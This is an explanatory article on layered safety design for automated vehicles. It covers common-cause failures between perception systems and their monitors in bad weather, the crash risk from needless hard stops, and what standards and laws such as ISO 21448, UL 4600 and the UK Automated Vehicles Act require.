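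*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out the steps that automated trucks driving between depots must take to leave the ODD safely. A truck must measure conditions such as snowfall correctly, recognise that they are outside its limits, and carry out the manoeuvre. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds about 97 per cent of the time.

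Fleet restrictions avoid that sequence by keeping vehicles away from the hazard. Waymo used them as an interim measure after the San Antonio flood and reduced its fleet before the November storm. They need no new vehicle technology and are one of the few safeguards that also reduce the number of cars one event can stop, but they work only if someone foresees the event.

### When layers fail together

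Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If two layers each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. If 10 per cent of each layer's failures come from a shared cause that disables both, the joint rate is about 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. A third layer with the same weakness would barely improve on that rate, however reliable it was otherwise.

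Heavy rain blurs camera images, scatters laser light and lengthens stopping distances all at once. A monitor that learned mostly from clear images may lose accuracy at the same time as the software it checks. A large safety margin cannot compensate for a stop sign that the car never recognises. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) reports a simulated test in which several kinds of extreme weather coincided and a tree partly hid a stop sign, and the system still had no reliable reading of the sign as the car approached it.

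The effect is easy to underestimate because layers can seem independent in any one kind of weather. Suppose heavy rain occupies 5 per cent of driving time. An obstacle detector and its monitor each fail once in 50 demands in heavy rain and once in 10,000 otherwise, and their failures are not connected in any other way. Over a year, each fails about once in 900 demands. Multiplying the two averages gives one joint failure in about 830,000 demands, but the actual rate is about one in 50,000, because almost all the failures happen in heavy rain.

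In this example, keeping the fleet parked in heavy rain would reduce joint failures to one in 100 million. If the operator failed to foresee a tenth of the rain, the rate would be about one in 500,000, still ten times lower than with no restriction.

A system's design can hide shared causes of failure. *Connected Dependability Cage* also describes a second monitor, for detecting unfamiliar scenes, which used only the camera in its first evaluation. A dirty lens could therefore affect both the camera's object detection and this monitor.

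The proof by Bansal and colleagues has a similar gap. They let the backup use lane detection because it is independent of obstacle detection, in the sense that neither feeds into the other. But both use the same sensor data, so rain could disable both even though they meet that definition. The guarantee excludes such double failures, but Bansal and colleagues calculate their effect on each design. If every fault has an even chance of spreading along each connection, a double failure leads to an unsafe action 75 per cent of the time with no backup, 50 per cent with a fully separate backup and 62.5 per cent with one that uses lane detection. The backup that uses lane detection therefore protects less well in these rare cases than a fully separate one, but it causes far fewer needless stops.

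### The case for fewer layers

Every layer can also cause harm. Suppose a monitor triggers one needless hard stop every 10,000 kilometres, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a rear-end crash. The monitor then causes one crash every 10 million kilometres. It is worth having only if it prevents more harm than that. Cruise's recall shows that regulators treat such braking as a defect even when it is rare.

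More software also means more to verify. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural-network monitors from its method because they would need their own training, assurance and operational design domain. Adding one to compensate for a system that can't be verified therefore leaves the developer with a second system that has the same problem. Interactions between layers can also cause problems. Jäger and colleagues note that safety filters can introduce chattering, in which commands switch rapidly back and forth.

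Some vehicles need little besides a margin. A shuttle at 15 km/h that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops within about 6.5 metres, or about 11 if its braking falls by half. A 15-metre margin covers a wide range of surfaces, and on a closed route the shuttle is unlikely to be hit from behind. Complicated friction estimates would add cost and possible faults for almost no benefit. The margin is still not the only safeguard, because the shuttle needs sensors that detect people and brakes that work, but a plain obstacle sensor, a second brake and a fence may be enough.

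### What standards and laws require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that can't pick out a pedestrian against low sun. Koopman and colleagues, who discuss an early draft, explain that it divides driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows about them. The developer must reduce the known unsafe scenarios and search for unknown ones. A larger margin can make a known scenario safe, but it doesn't replace the search.

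UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe throughout its life. The standard does not prescribe particular safeguards, but developers are expected to track indicators that could prove the argument wrong. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* suggests tracking the rate at which its trucks' system fails to detect snowfall.

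Type-approval rules, which decide whether a manufacturer may sell a vehicle, are more specific. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the limits of its ODD, respond to its own faults and be able to reach a minimal risk condition. The manufacturer must also manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and report on its performance in service. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 also goes beyond how the vehicle drives by requiring audits and data recorders, and its provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic treats some kinds of caution as a failing. It was probably not yet in force in late 2026, because governments have six months to object before a UN regulation takes effect.

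The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A car that avoids crashes by stopping wherever it is unsure could fail the legal requirement if it obstructs the road. Much of the Act depends on further regulations, and in 2025 the government was aiming to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

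A margin alone does not appear to be a sufficient safety argument under any of these five texts, though none forbids a design that relies mainly on one. The developer of the slow shuttle could write a short safety case based mainly on the 15-metre gap, but the case would still have to cover failed brakes, missed obstacles, the limits of the route and what the company does when something goes wrong in service.
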